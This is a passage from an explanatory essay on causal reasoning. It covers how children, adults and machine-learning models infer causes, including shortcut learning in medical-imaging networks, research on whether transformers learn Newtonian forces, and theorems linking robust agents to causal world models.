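A small causal model explains why. Assume that a third of all blocks are blickets and that the box lights up whenever at least one blicket is on it. Before any trial, the probability that B is a blicket is 1/3. After A and B light the box together, it is 3/5. If the box then stays dark with only A on it, B must be a blicket. If it lights up, A is enough to explain the first trial, and the probability for B goes back to 1/3. The model also predicts that judgments about B depend on how common blickets are. After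 Sobel and colleagues showed children that blickets were either rare or common, the four-year-olds' answers about B shifted accordingly.

The experiment rules out the simplest association learners but not all of them. Linda Van Hamme and Edward Wasserman (1994) revised the Rescorla-Wagner model so that it also adjusts the strength of an expected cue that is absent, and their version can lower the strength of B when A alone activates the box. The task was also easier than real problems. The children had only two blocks to consider and knew that blocks affect the box and not the other way round. The experimenter also chose when to put each block on, so a hidden common cause was unlikely.

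Children can also act on what they learn. In an earlier study, Gopnik and colleagues (2001) showed children that one block made the box work by itself and another did not. The researchers then put both blocks on the box and asked the children to make it stop. The children usually took off only the first block. A learner that treated the blocks only as predictors would have no reason, from the data alone, to expect that removing one would have any effect.

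Adults, too, learn causes better when they can intervene. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2003) asked people to work out which of several imaginary aliens could read the others' minds. From observation alone, participants did only moderately well. They did better when they could put a thought into one alien's head and see who else had it. (Some researchers hold that only people can reason from causal theories in this way.)

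### Seeing an effect that isn't there

Intervening is less helpful if people don't compare the result with what happens without the intervention. Helena Matute and colleagues, who review this research in *Illusions of causality* (2015), use a task in which participants play a doctor. They see one record at a time, each for a patient with a fictitious disease. The record shows whether the patient took a certain drug and whether the patient recovered. At the end, the participants rate how effective the drug is.

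Here is a set of 100 records of this kind, with invented numbers:

| | Recovered | Did not recover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Did not take it | 16 | 4 | 20 |

The usual measure is the contrast ΔP, the probability of the outcome given the cause minus its probability without the cause:

ΔP = 64/80 − 16/20 = 0.8 − 0.8 = 0

Patients recovered equally often with and without the drug, so these records give no reason to think it works. But participants who see data like these typically rate the drug as fairly effective. Matute and colleagues call this the illusion of causality. The illusion is stronger when the outcome is common, as recovery is here, and when the supposed cause is common.

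One explanation is that people give too much weight to cases in which the cause and the outcome occur together. In the table, 64 patients took the drug and recovered. If only 20 of the 100 patients had taken the drug, with the same recovery rate of 80% in both groups, there would have been 16 such cases, and ΔP would still be zero. Someone who counts every case that seems to fit the theory, meaning recovery with the drug or no recovery without it, would get 68 out of 100 in the table and 32 in the hypothetical case.

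Uncertainty about the drug's effect doesn't explain why people think better of it when more patients take it. Because only 20 patients went without the drug, the 95% confidence interval for ΔP runs from about −0.2 to +0.2, so the drug might help a little, but it might also do harm. The interval would be just as wide if 20 patients had taken the drug and 80 had not.

People can create the illusion themselves in versions of the task where they decide who gets the drug. They tend to give it to most of the patients, especially if they want them to recover, and so see many recoveries with treatment and few without it. Fernando Blanco, Matute and Miguel Vadillo (2011) found that participants who gave the drug more often also believed more strongly that it worked. Like the researchers with the blicket detector, these participants were intervening, but they left too few patients untreated to make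 a good comparison.

Training can help. Itxaso Barberia and colleagues (2013) let teenagers try a bogus product that supposedly improved their performance, then revealed the trick and taught them why they should have compared their performance with and without it. In a later drug task, these students showed a weaker illusion than students who had not yet had the lesson. This suggests that people can make the comparison but often don't, like the viewers who missed the shrinking child.

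### One cause or two

People also prefer explanations with fewer causes. Tania Lombrozo, in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (2007), asked participants to diagnose an alien with two symptoms. The alien could have one disease that caused both symptoms, or two diseases that each caused one. When participants didn't know how common the diseases were, nearly all chose the single disease.

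Preferring a single cause is often sensible. If each disease affects 1 in 100 aliens and they occur independently, one disease is 100 times as probable as a particular pair. But if the single disease affects 1 in 1,000 aliens and each of the other two affects 1 in 10, the pair occurs in 1 in 100 aliens and is ten times as probable as the single disease. Participants took frequencies into account when Lombrozo provided them, but many still chose the single disease when the pair was more probable. Most people switched to the pair only when the evidence heavily favoured it. Some who chose an improbable single disease later overestimated how often they had seen it.

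In Lombrozo's last experiment, participants could overcome their preference for simpler explanations when the information about probability clearly favoured a more complicated one. She suggests that people treat simplicity as a sign of probability, and that this influences them most when the evidence is unclear.

People reviewing a machine-learning model usually have unclear evidence, and there may be no simple explanation to find, as when the model combines the votes of a thousand weak cues. If a cue is right 52% of the time, and yes and no are equally common for both the cue and the outcome, ΔP is only 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04. That is far too small to detect in 100 records, and people see effects in such records even when ΔP is zero.

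Human causal reasoning needs little data and is suited to acting on a few strong causes. A four-year-old needs only a couple of trials to work out which block to take off a box. But this reasoning isn't reliable by default, because people tend to neglect cases where the cause is absent and stop at the first simple explanation. It is also of little use for weak signals spread over many variables. A reviewer who knows how something works may still notice a decisive fact that the model has no data on, such as a broken leg, but needs a proper comparison to find out whether a suspected cause has any effect.

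## Why an accurate model can rest on the wrong variables

A reviewer who can't see the patterns inside a model has little to judge it by except its accuracy on cases held back from training. A high score is good evidence that the model has learned more than coincidences. But the model may also rely on the make of a scanner, how the cases were selected, or the care that earlier patients received. Held-back cases from the same source contain those patterns too, so the score stays high.

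### Coincidences among 10,000 variables

Suppose a laboratory measures 10,000 variables in each of 100 patients, half of whom have a disease, and none of the variables is related to the disease. At the usual 5% significance level, about 500 of them will still appear associated with it. The strongest correlation will be near 0.4, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

A model that adds up the 500 variables that passed the test, counting each in the direction that fits the data, will look even better, because it will classify practically all 100 patients correctly. On new patients, it will be right half the time. Small advantages add up here as they did with the thousand weak cues, but these advantages exist only in the 100 patients. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* likewise warns that neural networks can find patterns even in datasets of purely random numbers.

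Testing on held-out data reveals this quickly. In 100 new patients, the variable that was strongest in the original data will usually have a correlation between −0.2 and 0.2. About 25 of the 500 variables will pass the test again, half of them in the opposite direction. This check works only if the new patients played no part in choosing the variables. If the laboratory picks its 500 variables using all 100 patients and then sets 20 aside for testing, the model will still look almost perfect on those 20.

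More data of the same kind also helps. With 10,000 patients, about 500 unrelated variables would still pass a 5% test, because 5% of them pass at any sample size. But the strongest correlation would be only about 0.04, too weak to be mistaken for a strong predictor.

Testing a model on randomly held-out records does not expose patterns that come from the source of the data. Developers usually choose held-out records this way, which puts the same hospitals, admission rules and treatments in both the training and test sets. An association that comes from any of these is about as strong in the held-out cases as in the training cases.

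### Beer, beans and knees

To show how easily a model can rest on the wrong variables, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays who avoids drinking beer and who avoids eating refried beans, which should be impossible. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, the data included over 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of arthritis. Luck is an unlikely explanation with that many images, and the researchers rule out both "mere chance" and the possibility that knees contain hidden information about beer drinking.

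The researchers link the predictions from knee X-rays to several confounding variables. *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an article from their own institution, Dartmouth Health, mentions differences in X-ray equipment and in the markers that clinics put on their images. In a separate study of the same collection, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (2024), Koback, Hill and colleagues trained a network to recognise which clinical centre had taken an X-ray, and it was right more than 95% of the time. Patients also differed considerably between centres. Where people live can affect both what they eat and which clinic X-rays their knees, so it can confound the link between diet and image.

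The clinics don't have to differ much for this to work. In an invented example with two equally large clinics, 30% of patients avoid refried beans at one and 55% at the other. A model that identified only the clinic would get an AUC of 0.63. This doesn't prove that the clinic explains the real result, since the researchers found that several variables contributed.

Hill and colleagues report that preprocessing the images could not simply remove or adjust the features that served as shortcuts. Dartmouth Health calls the attempts "only marginally successful", because the networks learned other patterns instead. Hill says that a network could even learn to predict the year of an X-ray. If many details of an image each reveal the clinic, a network can still identify the clinic after one of them is removed.

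More knee X-rays from the same clinics would not help either, and might make the network better at recognising the clinics. The problem was easy to spot here because the task was absurd. If a network appeared to predict heart disease from knee X-rays with the same AUC, people might believe it. Hill and colleagues want a higher standard of proof for claims that medical images contain a newly discovered attribute.

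### Pneumonia at three hospitals

Shortcuts in X-rays were already well known by then. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, and tested them on images from an Indiana hospital network. The records listed pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

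A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together reached an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from both. Its AUC was 0.805 for Mount Sinai patients alone, 0.733 for NIH patients alone and 0.815 for patients in Indiana. The combined AUC can be higher than either hospital's own because it depends on comparing pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without, who may come from different hospitals. Given the rates of pneumonia, in about 73% of the pairs the patient with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the one without it from the NIH. The network could rank all of these pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. If it did, and ranked pairs from the same hospital as well as it did in the separate tests, the combined AUC would be about 0.93. When Zech and colleagues ranked the patients by hospital alone, without using the images, the AUC was 0.861.

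Another network identified the source hospital of Mount Sinai and NIH images with more than 99.9% accuracy. In a sample of NIH images, most parts of the picture were enough on their own to identify the hospital. One strong cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals.

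| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital an image came from did not help predict pneumonia, the network performed about equally well on images from the training hospitals and from Indiana. The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network performed on images from the training hospitals, but its performance in Indiana did not improve. Whether it got worse there is less certain, because the Indiana data contained only 39 images with pneumonia and the confidence intervals are wide.

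Using data from a single hospital doesn't solve the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

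Pooling the data did not clearly make diagnosis worse. In Indiana, the network trained on data from both hospitals did at least as well as the networks trained on data from only one, which had AUCs of 0.725 and 0.756. But anyone who saw only its AUC of 0.931 would have expected it to do much better there than it did.

### How filtering creates a pattern

An association can also appear because of who gets into the data, as with the firm that hired only people with a strong degree or long experience. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, 1% have a broken wrist and 1% have kidney stones, and the two conditions are unrelated. Everyone with either condition goes to the local clinic, along with 200 people who have other complaints.

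| | Kidney stones | No kidney stones | Share with kidney stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town, broken wrist | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Town, no broken wrist | 99 | 9,801 | 1% |
| Clinic, broken wrist | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Clinic, no broken wrist | 99 | 200 | 33% |

In the clinic's records, a broken wrist seems to protect people from kidney stones. A patient whose wrist is fine must have come for some other reason, and kidney stones are a common one. The physician and statistician Joseph Berkson described this effect in hospital data in 1946.

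Knowing who has a broken wrist would help a model trained on these records predict which of the clinic's patients have kidney stones. But the model would be useless for screening the town, and breaking a wrist does not prevent kidney stones. Ten times as many records from the clinic would show the same 1% and 33%, and so would records from a clinic in the next town if people go there for the same reasons. Exposing the effect requires data on people who never went to a clinic.

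Researchers can create such associations when they put a dataset together. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt the kind of dataset these groups had used. It had 408 images of patients with COVID-19, taken from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 images without it, all from the NIH. The source of an image therefore determined its label, and a network could use any visible difference between the sources to predict COVID-19.

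The networks did well on held-out images from this dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region in Spain. Maps of the important regions often highlighted the left and right markers, as well as arrows that occurred only in the collection from publications. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped markers between images. A marker typical of the COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did poorly elsewhere, although the researchers had expected a dataset from a single region to be safer.

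### When good care looks like low risk

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several kinds of model for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. About 10% did. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and send low-risk patients home with antibiotics. One method produced rules that people could read, including one that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying. The computer scientist Rich Caruana, whose 2015 paper with several colleagues made the case widely known, explains why in *Transparent ML* (2017). Doctors considered pneumonia patients with asthma to be at very high risk, so they treated them aggressively and often put them in intensive care. People with asthma also tend to seek help sooner. The earlier and more aggressive treatment lowered their risk of death below that of other patients.

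The rule was therefore correct about the patients in the data, and following it could have killed people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of asthma patients die when they get intensive treatment and 20% would die if the hospital sent them home:

P(death given asthma) = 0.05

P(death given asthma and do(send home)) = 0.20

A model trained on past records estimates the death rate among asthma patients under the care they received, but someone deciding whom to send home needs to know the death rate among patients sent home. For every 1,000 asthma patients the hospital sends home based on the model's estimate, 200 would die instead of 50.

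This mistake differs from the one with the knee X-rays. Asthma arguably did lower the death rate, because it led doctors to give patients better care, including intensive care. But the hospital was deciding what care to give, and the model's estimate was based on patients who had already received the usual care.

More records would have made the estimate of 5% more precise but no safer to act on, and held-out data would have confirmed it. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana points out that a model scores higher accuracy on the test set by learning such patterns. Among his other examples, a history of chest pain or heart disease also predicted a lower risk. In his view, the model would suit a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen under the usual care, but it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

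The most accurate models in the comparison were neural networks, but the researchers chose logistic regression for real patients because they could read its weights. A neural network trained on the same records could easily have learned the asthma pattern, along with others that no one would have thought to look for.

Doctors' decisions can also affect what appears in medical images. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Doctors probably measure the lesions that worry them, so the ruler indicates that a doctor already suspected cancer. Zech and colleagues raise a similar concern about collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network may learn to detect the tube,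 and it would then do well on any hospital's archived images but miss new patients who don't have a tube yet.

### Testing for shortcuts

The most obvious test is to try the model on data from another hospital. Kelly and colleagues cite a review in which only 6% of 516 studies of medical imaging algorithms had done so. A large drop in performance suggests that the model relied on a shortcut, though it can have other causes, such as hospitals labelling images by different standards. A good result doesn't rule out a shortcut, because some shortcuts also work at other hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both of their datasets. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, detecting sex will help a network pass the test at the second one too.

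Another option is to hide parts of the image, as Lee and colleagues did when they blurred the heart in MRI scans. *Mask of Truth* applies this test and reports strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays, but no sign of them in eye photographs used to detect glaucoma. Shortcuts may still have played a role in the eye photographs, since a network can use the wrong feature within the right region.

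In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) developed a test for whether a diagnostic network uses a specific variable, such as the patient's age, as a shortcut. They gave the network a second task, predicting age, and varied that task's influence on training, from pushing the network to represent age as clearly as possible to pushing it to discard information about age. This produced 125 versions of the same model. For each version, they measured how well a new final layer could predict age and how much diagnostic error rates differed between younger and older patients. If versions with more information about age also have more unequal error rates, they conclude that the model uses age as a shortcut.

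For effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.22. It rose to 0.67 when the researchers removed patients until those with effusion were on average 11 years older than the rest. When they balanced the ages, there was no significant correlation. The test thus responds to shortcuts that the researchers deliberately strengthened or weakened. Using the same test, they also found that a network for detecting enlarged hearts not only contained information about race but used it as a shortcut. Some versions of the network that represented race less clearly were fairer without being less accurate.

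Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than patients with other skin conditions, the network represented age clearly, and its errors were very unequal across ages. Surprisingly, the test found no significant correlation between how clearly the network represented age and how unequal its errors were, so Brown and colleagues looked for other explanations, such as acne looking different in older people. But the correlation for acne was only slightly weaker than for effusion (0.18 with a p-value of 0.07, against 0.22 with a p-value of 0.016).

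The test can only find shortcuts that somebody already suspects and has data on. It would have missed the inverted colours at Mount Sinai unless someone had recorded which machine took each picture. It shows whether a shortcut is present but not how much it matters. It also defines a shortcut more narrowly than usual, as an effect that makes a model less fair without improving its performance much, so it would miss a shortcut that causes equally many errors in every group.

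*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that adds one disease to a real chest X-ray and is designed to leave everything else unchanged. If adding a lung mass raises a model's estimate of the chance that the patient has a hernia, the model is probably using signs of one disease as evidence of another. Radiologists judged 93% of the edited images realistic, and for the six diseases the researchers kept in the study, the requested disease was visible in 89% to 99% of the images.

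The researchers tested four existing models, and all appeared to use such shortcuts. ElixrB, a large general-purpose model, was the most affected. When the program added a different disease, ElixrB's predictions for pneumonia and for fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 percentile points. Training a new model on both real and edited images mostly removed the effect and improved its AUC for five of the six diseases at outside hospitals. It also introduced a new error, a tendency to underestimate a disease when another was present, because every edited image had exactly one added disease.

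A prediction can change for reasons other than a shortcut. Pneumonia is common in people with lung cancer, so it is reasonable to suspect pneumonia in someone with a lung mass. The editing program also makes unrequested changes. When Cooke and colleagues asked for fluid in the lungs, radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images, and in 35% to 50% of those made for the other diseases. A model that reports an enlarged heart in these images may be right. The program may also make changes that people can't see, and the pictures of dogs labelled "cat" showed that a network can respond to such changes. The study did not look for shortcuts other than the six diseases, such as a hospital's markers.

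Neither method would have caught the problem with asthma. Switching the asthma entry from "no" to "yes" would have lowered the predicted risk, but the researchers already knew that from the rule. The model would probably also have passed a test at another hospital if the doctors there treated asthma patients just as aggressively. The researchers recognised the danger because they could read the rule and knew how hospitals treat people with asthma.

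## Whether newer AI systems learn causes

The popular contrast between machines that find correlations and people who reason about causes fits the asthma case, but it is less obviously true of systems that were trained on much of what people have written about causes, or that can run experiments.

### Prediction and theory

In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) defend the contrast between machine-learned correlations and human causal reasoning. Their main example is the large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. They imagine a model trained in 1633 on everything written by then. Nearly all of that text put the Earth at the centre of the universe, so the model would have called Galileo's theory wrong. In their view, a language model gets things right only when true claims happen to outnumber false ones in its training text.

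Felin and Holweg argue that people can do better because people can believe something that the evidence doesn't support yet. They call this a data-belief asymmetry. Such a belief gives someone a reason to look for new data, and a theory of how the thing could work helps them decide which data to look for. Their main example is the aeroplane. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no bird heavier than 50 pounds can fly and concluded that humans couldn't either. In 1903, the year the Wright brothers succeeded, the New York Times estimated that powered flight would take another one to ten million years. The Wright brothers divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, so they knew what to experiment on. LeConte had found an association between weight and flight among birds, but the question was what would happen if someone built a machine with different wings and an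 engine.

The example also counts against the contrast, because the people who trusted the old data were human scientists. Felin and Holweg acknowledge that they picked a case in which the unpopular belief turned out to be right. Many such beliefs are wrong, including one they mention, the astronomer Tycho Brahe's faith in astrology. People also may not reason from theories often. *Theory-Based Decisions*, an introduction to the school of thought that Felin and Holweg draw on, says that envisioning the future through causal logic "may be an infrequent activity".

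*Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), a debate about whether AI can plan for companies, includes several replies. Felipe Csaszar objects that people, too, learn only from past experience. He thinks AI systems can find new ideas by searching far more options than people can, by having several models criticise a plan, and by combining language models with other kinds of model. Karim Lakhani says that most innovation recombines existing knowledge and that the Wright brothers built on 30 years of research. He accepts that language models lack causal reasoning but would compare them with real experts, who rarely use pure causal logic either.

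*A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig*, an informal reply from April 2024, makes two other points. The first is that a language model will express beliefs that go beyond the evidence if a user tells it to play a contrarian. This point is weak, because the model in the example suggests that tables may be conscious, and the prompt doesn't help it pick out the odd beliefs that are worth testing. The second is that an experiment is a sequence of actions, which a model could learn to predict just as it learns to predict words. This point is more important, because a system that runs experiments can gather new data.

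Neither side has much direct evidence. In the 2026 debate, Felin cites a study by Bonelli (2025), which found that venture capitalists who adopted machine-learning tools invested more in companies that resembled past successes and less in the unusual ones that occasionally become very large. Csaszar, on the other side, cites *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), in which experienced investors preferred a language model's business plans, on average, to plans entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading start-up accelerator. But a plan that investors rate highly may still fail as a business. Felin also says that language models trained only on text from before a certain year, such as 1913, are a real version of the 1633 thought experiment. He is sure that they can't reason about the future but reports no test of them.

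Part of Felin and Holweg's argument is out of date. They cited François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles, as a test of whether AI can solve problems it hasn't seen before, and held that the systems of the time relied on memorised answers. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version of the test. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain everything such models do, though the score doesn't show that the model forms causal theories. Felin and Holweg say in a note that future AI might replicate the reasoning they consider human.

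### Accurate orbits and the wrong force

The motion of planets makes a cleaner test, because the right theory is known. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. That is enough to predict where an undisturbed planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and the planet:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Together with Newton's laws of motion, this formula also predicts what would happen if the sun were twice as heavy or if something knocked the planet off course. A fitted ellipse describes only the planet's current orbit.

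Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a program that predicts orbits also learns the law behind them. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next positions. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins so that positions would resemble words. The transformer predicted positions in new solar systems very well. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of guessing that each planet stays where it is.

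To find out what the transformer had learned, they used a method they call an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is the kind of pattern it tends to assume when a few examples leave several possibilities open. The method is easiest to follow in a simpler case that they also tested, a line of five squares. The network reads a list of moves such as "right, stay, right, left" and learns to predict which move may come next. Different lists can end on the same square, and only the square matters for what can happen afterwards. The probe works like this:

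1. Give each square a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the network, meaning train it a little further, to predict the label from the moves, using only 100 examples.
3. Let it label other lists of moves.
4. Repeat this with 100 different sets of labels, starting from the original network each time.

If the network represents each list by the square it ends on, it will give two lists that end on the same square the same label every time, and will often give different labels to lists that end on different squares. Vafa and colleagues score both tendencies, with 1 for perfect and 0 for uninformative. The transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same square alike and 0.68 for telling different squares apart, although all its top predictions were legal moves. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored higher on both, at 0.78 and 0.92.

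For the orbits, the equivalent of the square is the planets' masses and their positions and velocities relative to the sun, because in Newton's theory these determine the rest of the orbit. The transformer again did poorly, often giving similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

The researchers then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force itself. For our solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also trained it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 solar systems and used a program that searches for formulas to summarise its predictions. For five random samples, the program found five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), and three did not include distance. When the researchers replaced the transformer with a simple model that received the true masses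 and positions, the same program found Newton's law in all five samples.

The comparison is a little unfair to the transformer. A light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, because a heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is also harder to move. The transformer saw only positions, so it couldn't have worked out the planet's mass, which the force depends on. The researchers reduced this problem by including two known forces from each test system in the training data. They also trained a new transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements do reveal both masses. Its predictions gave the formula m₁/exp(r), which is still wrong, although the force does grow with one of the masses and fall with distance.

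Experiments by Vafa and colleagues with the board game Othello suggest what such networks learn instead. When they fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, the reconstructed board was often wrong but allowed the same next moves as the real one. In the probe, too, the networks were more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both. The networks had trained only on predicting moves, which doesn't require telling such boards apart.

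A network can score low on the probe and still have learned something useful. A transformer trained on Othello scored no better than an untrained one at treating identical boards alike, and worse at telling different boards apart. Yet after fine-tuning, it identified which player had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one. Still, across the five types of network tested, those with better probe scores tended to learn such new tasks better.

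### What changes when the design changes

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the transformer had failed, starting with the bins. A new network treats neighbouring bins as if they were as unrelated as two random words, and has to learn from the data that they are close together. The transformer released by Vafa and colleagues had only partly learned this. A circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds, and a network that can't tell how far apart two points are will have trouble with a law that depends on distance.

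Fewer bins help because each one appears more often in the training data. In a simplified one-dimensional test, Liu and colleagues measured how the error in the network's map of positions depends on the number of bins and the amount of data. According to their formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally accurate map.

Liu and colleagues also tried giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, which Vafa and colleagues had found worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues explain that plain numbers did worse because, when the network predicts a long stretch of orbit, each small error feeds into the next prediction, and the predicted planet may crash into the sun or fly away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount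 of noise, plain numbers gave more accurate predictions than bins at every dataset size they tried.

This network still did not represent forces precisely. It had learned something closer to Kepler's approach, fitting an ellipse to the 100 positions it could see and continuing the curve. The researchers then let the network see only the last two positions. Newton's laws need no more than that if the time step Δt is short:

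next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²

For example, a planet might be on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where the sun's pull there causes an acceleration of 1. With a time step of 0.2, a planet now at (1, 0) was at about (0.980, −0.199) one step ago. Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull moves it back by 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. The network can't fit an ellipse to only two points, so it has to account for the pull.

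To see what each network represented, Liu and colleagues looked for weighted sums of its internal values that matched the force or the shape of the ellipse. In the table, 1 is a perfect match.

| Positions the network can see | Match with the force | Match with the ellipse | Long-range predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | More accurate |

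Changing the network's design, but not the physics, moved it from one kind of solution towards the other. The network that better matched the force made less accurate predictions, so anyone choosing between the two by accuracy would have picked the one that fits ellipses.

It is less clear how much the network with two positions has learned about forces. Rearranging the formula above gives the acceleration from three successive positions, so a network that holds the last two positions and a good prediction of the next one contains the force, in a sense, whether or not it computed the force first. Liu and colleagues also did not repeat the fine-tuning test that the original transformer had failed. As with race in the diagnostic networks, finding information inside a network doesn't show that the network would use it for a new task.

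Liu and colleagues also used simpler orbits, with a single strength of gravity throughout, while Vafa and colleagues gave different suns different masses. If the sun's mass varies, two positions aren't enough to predict the third, because they don't show how strong the pull is. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew Newton's laws, and nobody has a similar rule for what a network should ignore in hospital records.

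Liu and colleagues suspect that a network with the right mechanism would perform better in situations unlike its training data. A direct test would be to give a simulated planet a sudden push and check whether the network predicts the planet's new path.

### What it takes to adapt to any change

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent that makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. For a perfect agent, the model is exact. Earlier work had shown that a causal model is enough for making good decisions after such changes.

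The proof shows how to extract the causal model from the agent's decisions. In the penthouse worlds, for example, an agent guesses whether a random person earns a high salary and gets a point for each correct guess. Someone has given everyone in group A a penthouse and set everyone's salary in group B to low. The agent learns what share of people come from group A and nothing else about the person.

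If everyone comes from group B, the agent should guess "low". As the share from group A rises, it should switch to "high" once a high salary becomes more probable than not:

share from group A × P(Y=1 given do(X=1)) > 0.5

In the Forward world, where the penthouse raises pay, P(Y=1 given do(X=1)) is 0.82, so a perfect agent switches when the share passes 61%. In the other two worlds, the probability is 0.5, so the agent has no reason to prefer "high" even when the share is 100%. An observer can calculate the effect of the penthouse from the share at which the agent switches, without asking the agent about causes.

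The theorem has several conditions:

- The environment has a finite set of variables, each with a limited number of values, and a fixed causal structure. The changes are interventions on these variables and mixtures of such interventions.
- The range of changes must cover the variables that matter for the agent's score. Good results at one other hospital would not be enough.
- The agent must know, or be able to find out, which change has happened.
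- Its score must stay close to the best possible score after each change. The further it may fall short, the less accurate the extracted model.
- No single decision may be best under all circumstances, because an agent could then do well without knowing anything.
- The decision must not affect the score through other variables in the environment. A bet on the weather meets this condition, but choosing a medical treatment doesn't, because the treatment works by changing the patient's body.

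A later theorem covers some tasks in which the agent's actions do change the environment. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Everitt and two colleagues showed that an agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals that each take many steps must have learned to predict the effects of its actions. This result assumes the agent can observe the full state of its environment.

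Neither theorem implies that ordinary training produces such agents. The transformer that predicted orbits did not have to deal with changes in the force of gravity, and the pneumonia networks did worse at a new hospital than at the ones they were trained on. The theorems do offer a way to judge a system by what it does. If it keeps making good decisions after many different interventions, it is doing more than finding correlations, whatever its designers trained it to predict.

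### Causes in the training text

Pearl's statement that no amount of data can reveal the effects of interventions is about passive observation. A language model reads text passively, but the text includes reports of other people's interventions. For example, the model can learn from a sentence about a randomised trial what happened when researchers set a variable themselves. Many sentences also state directly that one thing causes another.

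Passive training can teach a system to experiment. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained simple agents only to imitate an expert who ran experiments and then used the results. When the agents later acted on their own, they experimented on new problems and discovered causal links that had never occurred in their training data. This supports the informal reply to Felin and Holweg that a model can learn to experiment by predicting actions, at least in small artificial worlds where an expert has demonstrated how.

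A model trained on many causal facts can look better at causal inference than it is. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4 the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which one affects the other. It was right 97% of the time on a standard collection of such pairs. Researchers had built the collection to test programs that infer the direction from measurements, but GPT-4 received no measurements. It could also reproduce parts of the collection, so some of the answers may have been in its training data.

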